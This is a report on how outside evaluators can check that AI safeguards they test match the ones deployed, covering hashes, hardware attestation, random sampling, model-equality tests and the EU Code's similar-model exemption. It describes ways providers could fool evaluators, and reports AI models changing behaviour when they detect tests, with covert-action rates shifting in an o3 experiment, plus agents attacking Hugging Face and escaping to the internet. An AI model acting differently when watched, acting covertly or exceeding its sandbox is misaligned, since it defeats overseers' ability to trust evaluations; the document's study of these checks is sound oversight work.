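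Outsiders may not get any records. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests for a model) over more than four months. The checks identified 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest keeping a log on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can change without others noticing. This would stop a developer from rewriting the log after an incident, but it would not stop anyone from making a false entry.

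### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256, so a developer can show that two filters are identical without revealing either.

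Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking hashes or digital signatures before a remote evaluation begins, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or cleaned-up model. A signature also proves who vouched for the file.

A matching hash covers only the file that was hashed. Suppose the developer hashes the classifier but keeps the threshold in a separate settings file. The hashes would match even if the public filter blocked requests that score above 0.7 and the restricted one blocked only those above 0.9. The evaluator should ask for hashes of everything that affects a verdict, including the rules, the settings and the software that prepares each request.

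A hash mismatch is less informative than a match. If the developer stores the classifier's numbers in another format, the hash changes even if every verdict stays the same. The evaluator then has to find out what differs and whether it matters.

Developers can also use a hash as a commitment. If a developer gives the evaluator the hash of the restricted filter today, an investigator who obtains the file a year later can check that it is the same one. If a file is very short, such as one that contains only a threshold, anyone with the hash could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which result matched, so the developer should add a long random string to the file first.

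None of this shows that the restricted product is running the file, because an engineer could calculate a correct hash from a stored copy while the servers ran something else.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation closes part of that gap. It is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running, and a typical exchange has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes the information that others need to check its signatures.
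2. The server loads the filter into a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and the chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The evaluator sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the filter they tested.

Without the random number, a developer could replay a statement from last month.

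The evaluator now relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer's engineers. They also have to assume that nobody has extracted the key, and the developer is well placed to try because the server is in its own building. Tlaie and Farrell classify attacks that infer secrets from a machine's power use or timing as work for elite attackers, which is somewhat reassuring.

The chip's hash may also leave out data that the filter reads later. If the filter fetches its rules from a database every hour, the rules can change while the chip's statement remains correct.

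Attestation describes only one machine, so a developer could show the evaluator a server with the right filter and send customers' requests to another. To prevent this, the protected program can create its own encryption key and include it in the signed attestation. Customers who encrypt their requests with that key then know that only the attested program can read them.

Tlaie and Farrell considered trusted execution environments the most promising way to keep a developer's material private during a remote evaluation, but in March 2025 they did not know whether such hardware could handle models with billions of parameters. This uncertainty matters less for a filter, which is usually much smaller than the model it protects.

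Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. Such a proof shows mathematically that a given output came from a program committed to in advance, and it reveals nothing else about the program. These proofs have required too much computation to be practical. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites work from 2022 in which one proof took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model.

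### Secure facilities

In a secure facility, outside evaluators can test the hidden item itself without being able to take it away. The facility might be a room at the developer's offices or an isolated computer system that evaluators reach remotely. Ideally the evaluator cannot copy the filter, and the developer cannot see the test requests, because a developer who saw them could make the filter block exactly those requests.

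Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations because the developer keeps full control over access and the risk of theft is lower. They consider it unfeasible to require such evaluations internationally, since AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments might see foreign inspectors as spies. They suggest that developers admit evaluators voluntarily in the meantime.

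For remote tests, they treat security as a problem of information flow, in which only the authorised person should receive information, and only the information agreed on. Their precautions include isolated networks, limits on the kinds of query evaluators can send, and connections too slow for anyone to copy a large model unnoticed. Some of the threats they list are mundane, such as an evaluator leaving a password in an unsecured folder.

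Suppose the evaluator sends the usual 1,000 requests to the restricted filter in such a facility, and the filter blocks 930. This is direct evidence against the claim that the restricted filter stops at least 95 per cent, so the evaluator does not need to show that the public filter is equivalent. But the developer chose which copy to bring into the room, so the evaluator still needs a hash or an attestation to show that the same filter runs on the servers that customers use.

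### Random selection from arms control

Arms-control experts face the same problem with the instruments that inspectors use near nuclear warheads. The host country wants to supply the instrument itself because it worries that a foreign one will record secrets, but the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. Once the instrument has been near a warhead, the host will not let anyone take it apart.

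Random selection is a way out. The host supplies several supposedly identical instruments, and the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The host has to hand over all of them before it knows the choice. If *k* of *N* instruments are altered and the inspectors open *n*, the chance that they find at least one altered instrument is:

*P(detection) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)*

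Here *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 5 altered instruments among 20, and 4 opened, the chance of missing all five is:

*15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 ≈ 0.28*

The inspectors therefore have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one altered instrument. They would have to open nine instruments to raise that chance above 95 per cent. If the host had altered only one, opening four would reveal it 20 per cent of the time.

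However, altering a single instrument does the host little good, because the inspectors probably won't use it. If they open four instruments and use one of the other sixteen, a host that altered one would get it into use undetected only 5 per cent of the time. The host's best choice is to alter four, which still succeeds only about 9 per cent of the time. These figures assume that inspectors who open an altered instrument will recognise the alteration.

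An AI evaluator could use the same procedure on servers. The developer would set up 20 with the restricted filter, and the evaluator would pick four at random for a full inspection in a secure facility. A cheaper version would compare only the hashes of the installed software.

Checking for a match is harder with software than with instruments. If all 20 servers load their program from one central store, the evaluator can learn what they are all running by checking any one of them, but the developer can change them all a minute later. Inspectors can seal an instrument, but for software the evaluator would need repeated attestation or some other way to detect a change.

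Checking randomly chosen days solves part of this problem. At the end of each day, the developer would save the restricted product's requests and verdicts and give the evaluator a hash of the file. After 30 days, the evaluator would choose which days to check, and the developer would have to produce files for those days that match the hashes. If a looser filter had run on three of the 30 days, the evaluator would have a 43 per cent chance of catching it by checking five days and a 72 per cent chance by checking ten.

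Someone whom both sides trust would check a chosen day by running the saved requests through the approved filter and comparing the verdicts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a similar check for language models. The verifier repeats the provider's calculation with a trusted copy of the model and tests whether the results differ by more than harmless numerical noise would cause. A wrong model, a compressed version or a different sampling setting should cause larger differences.

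The developer could still save false verdicts each evening, so the evaluator should compare a few of them with what customers received. The method also fails if the developer can predict the evaluator's choice, or if nobody fixed the set of items beforehand.

### Statistical tests of whether two services run the same model

The methods described so far all need the developer's help. An evaluator who can send requests to both items can compare their answers instead. Researchers have developed such tests mainly for language models, because many companies sell access to the same openly available models and may run them differently, for example by compressing them to save money.

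Gao and colleagues ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. They send the same prompts to a reference copy and to the commercial service, several times each, because a model's answers vary. They then count the positions at which two answers have the same character and calculate, in simplified form:

*distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets*

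If both sets come from one model, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers at 14, and one answer from each set at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10, or 6. To learn whether 6 is large, the tester repeatedly compares the reference copy with itself and sees how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

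In trials with known alterations, the test typically detected 77 per cent of them with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as if the company had substituted another model. Each check cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

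A difference between two services does not necessarily mean that one is worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores. The test can also miss small alterations, so a pass does not prove that the services are identical.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *API-TAIL* that honest companies run the same model with different settings for randomness or repetition and with different standing instructions. A fair test has to accept all of these legitimate variations, but a dishonest company may substitute a cheaper model for only a tenth of requests. When Mei and colleagues adapted Gao's test to accept a range of legitimate settings, it never detected a 10 per cent substitution with 200 requests.

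Their own method uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. It corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, such as those caused by a change of settings, then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising. It flags a mismatch if there are more of these than legitimate settings would produce. In the main tests, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

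The method wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated checks. It detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. But when the answers were long, it detected one substitute, the previous release of the advertised model as served by its own developer, no more than 7 per cent of the time, even at a 25 per cent substitution rate. In 79 per cent of short-answer checks and 99 per cent of longer ones, the method also flagged a company that openly adds its own standing instructions. Mei and colleagues work for TokenRhythm Technologies and were testing their own invention, but they report these failures.

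*CertClaim* (2026) raises the same objection that existing tests either flag honest providers after authorised changes or miss models derived from the advertised one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined resellers of AI models and found one that advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers carried the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

Filters can be simpler to compare, because identical filters should agree on every request. The evaluator should therefore compare individual verdicts, not just totals. If the tested and hidden filters disagree on 1 per cent of requests, a random sample of 300 requests has a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one disagreement. The evaluator can't send those requests to the restricted product, but a cooperative customer could.

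An evaluator who chose requests carefully would need fewer attempts. Chauvin and colleagues look for inputs on which a language model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words or word fragments. At the lowest randomness setting, a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. The method requires only the model's output and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. For a filter, the equivalent would be requests that score just above or just below the threshold. An evaluator could resend them to the public service every week to check whether the filter had changed since the original tests.

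### When an identical item behaves differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. It recognized a test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software let the pollution controls work fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

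The Volkswagen diesel cars tested in the laboratory were the same as those on the road, so comparing software hashes or picking cars at random from the factory would not have revealed that they emitted more pollution outside the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes dishonest providers that recognise standard test questions, or that mix answers from the real model and a substitute to make the substitution harder to detect. A developer could similarly apply a stricter filter threshold to accounts it knows belong to evaluators. Evaluators can make themselves harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and sending requests that resemble those of real customers.

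An AI model can behave differently in tests and in real use without anyone programming it to. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish the two and adapt its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects evidence that it affects test results. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages.

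Models do not always put evaluation awareness into words. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for expressed awareness. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's reasoning and internal states, ideally in protected environments. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from that access, but the o3 experiment supports its conclusion because it required editing the model's reasoning, which is impossible with black-box access.

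A simple classifier that scores one request at a time probably can't detect that it is being tested. But if the developer built the internal monitor from a language model, it might flag fewer or more cases when its logs look artificial.

### A rare hidden condition

Volkswagen's software and an evaluation-aware model are both cases of a condition that changes behaviour and that the tester cannot see. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly such a condition can mislead a tester. The result uses four quantities:

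- *ε*, the largest share of test requests that meet the hidden condition;
- *δ*, the smallest share of requests in real use that meet it;
- *L*, how much more harm the system does when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- *m*, the number of test requests.

Srivastava compares a safe system with an unsafe one that responds in exactly the same way unless the condition holds. The evaluator draws test requests independently at random, sees only the outputs, and estimates the risk in real use. However clever the estimate, its expected error for at least one of the two systems is:

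*expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ*

The last factor is the chance that no test request meets the condition. When that happens, the evaluator sees the same results from both systems and must give both the same estimate, although their true risks differ by at least *δL*.

Suppose a filter works perfectly except on requests in one unusual file format, which it always lets through. The format makes up 0.1% of the evaluator's requests but 20% of those in the restricted product. So *ε* is 0.001, *δ* is 0.2 and *L* is 1.

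| Test requests | Chance that none is in the unusual format | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 2,996 | 5% | 0.25 percentage points |

The minimum is cautious. After 100 tests without a failure, the true risk could be zero or 20 per cent, so any single estimate must be off by at least 10 percentage points for one of the two filters. The last row uses Srivastava's figure for the number of requests needed for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the condition.

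If the condition never occurs in the tests, *ε* is zero and sending more requests does not help. This could easily happen with a surrogate. For example, a rule that relaxes the filter for customers of the restricted product would never apply to an account on the public service.

Choosing each request based on earlier answers may not help either. Srivastava constructs a case in which the condition is scattered so unpredictably that every choice has the same small chance of meeting it. In another case, the condition works like a password that whoever runs the system can produce but an evaluator could not find in any practical amount of time. This second result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

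These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not show that ordinary models contain such conditions. The main result also assumes that a system's other answers give no sign of the condition, but real systems may give some. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the formula for random tests follows from a short, easily checked argument.

An evaluator needs far fewer requests if they come from the restricted product's own traffic. In the example, 14 requests drawn at random from that traffic would have about a 96 per cent chance of including the unusual format, whereas the evaluator's original mix would need about 3,000 for the same chance. The developer could supply the traffic from the saved daily files, provided that these include allowed requests as well as blocked ones. Someone would have to judge which of the allowed requests were dangerous. If the evaluator chooses the days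 afterwards, neither the developer nor the software can identify the test requests at the time.

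## What do current rules and evaluators accept?

European rules already let developers of AI models use a form of surrogate evidence. If a new model is similar enough to one considered safe, its developer may skip some of the usual checks, including tests by outside evaluators. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the conditions in Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting.

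The Code gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most capable general-purpose models and the large-scale harms they might cause, which the Act calls systemic risks. Every developer must consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers compare models one risk at a time, so a new model may count as similar for biological weapons but not for cyber-attacks.

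### The conditions in Appendix 2

A model can serve as a *safe reference model* for a given risk if:

1. it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
2. the developer making the comparison knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

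The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's weights.

A new model counts as *similarly safe or safer* if:

1. the developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
2. its scores on relevant, up-to-date, light benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error;
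3. the developer knows of no difference, in safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

Developers may disregard a small gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.

They must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. The Code gives no figure, but small benchmarks need a wide margin. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of 200 questions correctly. If their results are independent, the true difference between them could plausibly be as much as 9 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that range to 2 points in either direction would take about 4,000 questions, though fewer may be enough if both models answer the same ones.

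A reference model can lose its status, for example after a serious incident. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or bring the newer model into full compliance. That is a long time if the incident exposed a fault that both models share. The Code partly makes up for this elsewhere by listing a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of a reason to update a model's risk report, which the developer should do within a reasonable time.

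### The duties that fall away

For a similarly safe model, the developer no longer has to:

- have independent external evaluators test the model for the risk in question;
- give outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified;
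- publish a summary of the model's report.

A developer whose models all qualify need not publish a summary of its safety framework either.

The developer must still report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report on the model that justifies the comparison and explains the absence of external evaluators. Appendix 2 also leaves in place the Code's requirement that developers test their safeguards, including under attack. The more a developer's judgement of the risk depends on its safeguards, the more thorough this testing must be.

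The loss of outside access matters particularly for safeguards. With access to both the released version and the version with the fewest safeguards, outsiders could have measured what the safeguards contribute and used that to check the developer's comparison.

### A smaller model and a new guard

Suppose a developer has assessed a large model for biological risk and wants to sell a smaller version through the same service, behind the same filter. The large model correctly answers 71 per cent of the questions on a biology benchmark, and the small one 58 per cent. Customers would use both in the same way, so the developer foresees no new route to harm.

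Making the model smaller may still have weakened its own refusals. Suppose the filter lets through 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the large model answers three of them while the small one answers 12. If half of the large model's answers would help an attacker but only a tenth of the small model's would, the expected number of helpful answers still falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The developer could then reasonably claim the exemption, provided it had measured how helpful the answers were. The claim would fail if the developer planned to publish the small model's weights, because anyone could then run the model without the filter, which would be a materially different route to harm.

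In another case, a new model also scores 71 per cent on the benchmark, but the developer has replaced the guard in front of it. The old guard blocked 970 of the 1,000 requests and the new one blocks 900, so the number that reach the model rises from 30 to 100. A developer who knows these figures could not claim the exemption unless another safeguard made up the difference.

The wording leaves room for a developer that has not tested the new guard to argue that it knows of no difference that would increase the risk. But the developer knows that the guard is new, and the Code lists safeguards among the characteristics to compare. The required safety margin also counts against treating ignorance as evidence of similarity. The stricter reading therefore seems right, and the developer should test both guards against the same attacks before making the claim.

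| Condition | Smaller version | Equal scores, new guard |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different route to harm | Met if the developer sells it in the same way | Probably met |
| Benchmark scores no higher | Met | Met |
| No known difference that materially increases the risk | Met if weaker refusals do not outweigh the loss of capability | Not met on these figures; in doubt if nobody has tested the guard |

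### Why light benchmarks say little about safeguards

Equal benchmark scores are almost no evidence that two guards are equivalent. The benchmarks measure what a model can do, and under the Code, developers should bring out the model's full capabilities when they test it. The Code treats refusals as a possible cause of misleadingly low results. A developer who follows this advice will keep the guard from affecting the test, so the second model would score 71 per cent with the old guard, the new one or none.

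Leaving the guard on would not help much. A guard that blocked a fifth of the questions at random would reduce the score from 71 to about 57 per cent, which could make the model look less capable. The test would show how the guard treats plainly worded exam questions, but an attacker would disguise a request. Zhang and colleagues found that a guard's refusal rate could range from 0 to 99 per cent depending on what it received.

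Light tests can be informative when they measure the right thing. In Kana and Pomerening's earthquake method, a gentle shake shows how a cabinet amplifies motion. The closest equivalent for a guard would be to give the two guards the same fixed set of dangerous requests, some of them disguised, and compare their verdicts on each. Appendix 2 does not specifically require this test.

### How the Code compares with engineering practice

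Like engineering practice, the Code requires detailed knowledge of the reference and a comparison of how harm could occur. It is laxer about the reference model's own record. The aerospace criteria in Welch's guidelines require the reference unit to have qualified through its own tests, whereas the Code accepts any model that was on the market before July 2025 if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think it unsafe. This difference probably matters less each year, because a new model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is well behind the most capable models.

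The Code also does not explicitly rule out chains of comparisons, whereas the aerospace criteria do. It exempts a similarly safe model from parts of the full assessment, which suggests that such a model has not completed the assessment and cannot become a reference itself. But a developer might read the text differently. If each of five successive models scored one point higher than the last and the developer treated each gain as negligible, the fifth would score five points above the only fully assessed model.

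Engineers also have someone else review the judgement of which differences matter. Under Welch's guidelines, an independent board approves the experts' view. The Code leaves the comparison to the developer and does not require the AI Office to approve it before release.

### Who can check the developer's comparison

The AI Office is best placed to check the justification for the comparison, because it receives it without redactions, except those that national security law requires, and can ask for more detail about the model's safeguards and tests. But if the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, it can let the developer send the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but need not include the justification for the comparison.

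The AI Office also needs enough staff to examine these claims. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs called its staff exceptional but few, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Other outsiders have even less information, since they may see neither a summary of the model's report nor the model without its safeguards. A developer could still invite an evaluator to check the comparison, and would have good reason to do so for a new guard.

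### The case for the exemption

Full assessments take time and money, and repeating one for a model that adds no new risk may achieve little. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, the effort should match the risk, and developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, and eight are smaller versions of the other two. The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so one outside team would need 200 business days to test all ten for a single risk. With the eight smaller models exempt, the team could spend up to 100 days on each large model and use the extra time to design new attacks or repeat failed tests.

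Qualified evaluators may also be scarce. The Code excuses a developer from external evaluation if it searched early and found nobody suitable, although the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Using scarce evaluators on a model that is less capable than its predecessor and has the same safeguards would be a poor choice. Scarcity is a much weaker reason to skip external evaluation when the safeguards are new, because new safeguards most need testing.

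### Whether developers have used it

It is unclear whether any developer has relied on the exemption. Developers send their justification to the AI Office and need not publish a summary for an exempt model, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody has used it.

METR (2025) published an example safety framework that companies can adapt to the Code, with a section on similarly safe or safer models. The example is partly a template, and METR cautions that it does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The section suggests that METR expected companies to need a policy on the exemption, but it is not evidence that any company has applied one.

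### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a four-level scale of assurance that describes how far outsiders have checked a developer's claims. The levels range from audits of limited length to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. In the running example, only an auditor above the lowest level would check which filter the restricted product was running. The scale does not cover a comparison that a developer makes alone under Appendix 2, because no auditor is involved.

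At higher levels, an auditor who wants to detect deception needs several independent sources besides access to the model, such as logs, staff interviews and release records, and enough time to compare them.

### What outside evaluators have seen

Government institutes and non-profit organisations have tested unreleased models for several years, usually by agreement with the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for release. Results from the early checkpoints were surrogate evidence about the released model, and assessors could use the final candidates to check whether those results still held.

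OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar sequence for a whole product. CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked and plan its tests, then attacked the released version. Its staff found two vulnerabilities that at first looked useless because of the product's other protections, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. The evidence about the product therefore came from testing the released version. UK AISI has similarly worked with OpenAI, attacking its safeguards against biological misuse.

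METR's work has moved from testing models towards examining developers' reasoning and internal safeguards. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) also had non-public material when it reviewed a section on automated research in another Anthropic report, and it found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk. METR's willingness to disagree with the developer despite having this access is some evidence of its independence.

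METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. This access reduces the "portfolio blindness" of audits that cover only public products.

Evaluators have also begun to test internal monitors directly, the kind of safeguard completely hidden in the running example. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 project in which METR attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI has mentioned a similar exercise with METR. An evaluator with such access does not need a surrogate for the monitor, at least for the version and conditions tested. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers provide the access and computing credit it needs.

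### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could examine a restricted filter, its release records and its logs without relying on the public version. By November, both companies had begun giving evaluators this access, but on very different terms.

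Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These exclusions could matter for surrogate evidence, because METR might need customer data to check which requests a restricted filter receives, and it could not fully check a claim that two models share a design without seeing their architecture.

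Anthropic's other arrangements give evaluators less freedom. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

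On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. OpenAI promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each pilot is much narrower than that list suggests. The table combines details from Reuters, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

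| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions; pre-approved staff |
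| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a wider test of monitors is not yet agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

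METR's findings about the largest training run will be direct evidence about that run and surrogate evidence about any other. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests. This assessment may show whether the company could detect a problem, but not necessarily whether a particular safeguard works. As thezvi notes, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

Under Apollo's terms, access to staff does not always provide usable evidence. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is unrelated to hardware attestation. If an engineer mentioned that a restricted product runs last year's filter, for example, Apollo could look for a release record that proves it. Without one, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused,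 Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also redact supporting evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Several researchers consider this a retreat from the September promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for outside investigators, whom the company had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Its terms improve on testing only public products, but they don't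 give assessors employee-level access.

Evaluators may also lack the time to read a safeguard's records, even when they have access to them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site for two days at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. The researchers acknowledged the problem in their own report, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

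### How evaluators word conclusions about what they did not see

Careful evaluators name the systems their conclusions cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excludes the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Extending a conclusion to weaker models follows the same reasoning as the Code's benchmark condition. This is reasonable for a risk that grows with capability, but not for a claim about safeguards, because a weaker model may lack them.

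Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes the version it tested for one assessment as a near-final checkpoint "representative of GPT-5.3-Codex". This makes clear that Apollo did not test the released model, but calling the checkpoint "representative" is an equivalence claim that needs support, such as a list of what changed before release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who has too little evidence about a hidden safeguard can also decline to assess it.

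Statements about redactions need similar care. In its report on the four developers, METR says that none of the information it redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is useful because readers cannot judge the redacted passages themselves. But the assurance can cover only what METR saw and then withheld, not what a company never showed it.

Test conditions can limit what evaluators can conclude as much as restricted access does. When OpenAI's models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI explained that the tests had used reduced safeguards and "did not reflect ordinary deployment". That is a good reason not to assume that the released product would behave the same way, but it is not evidence that the product's full safeguards would have stopped the models.
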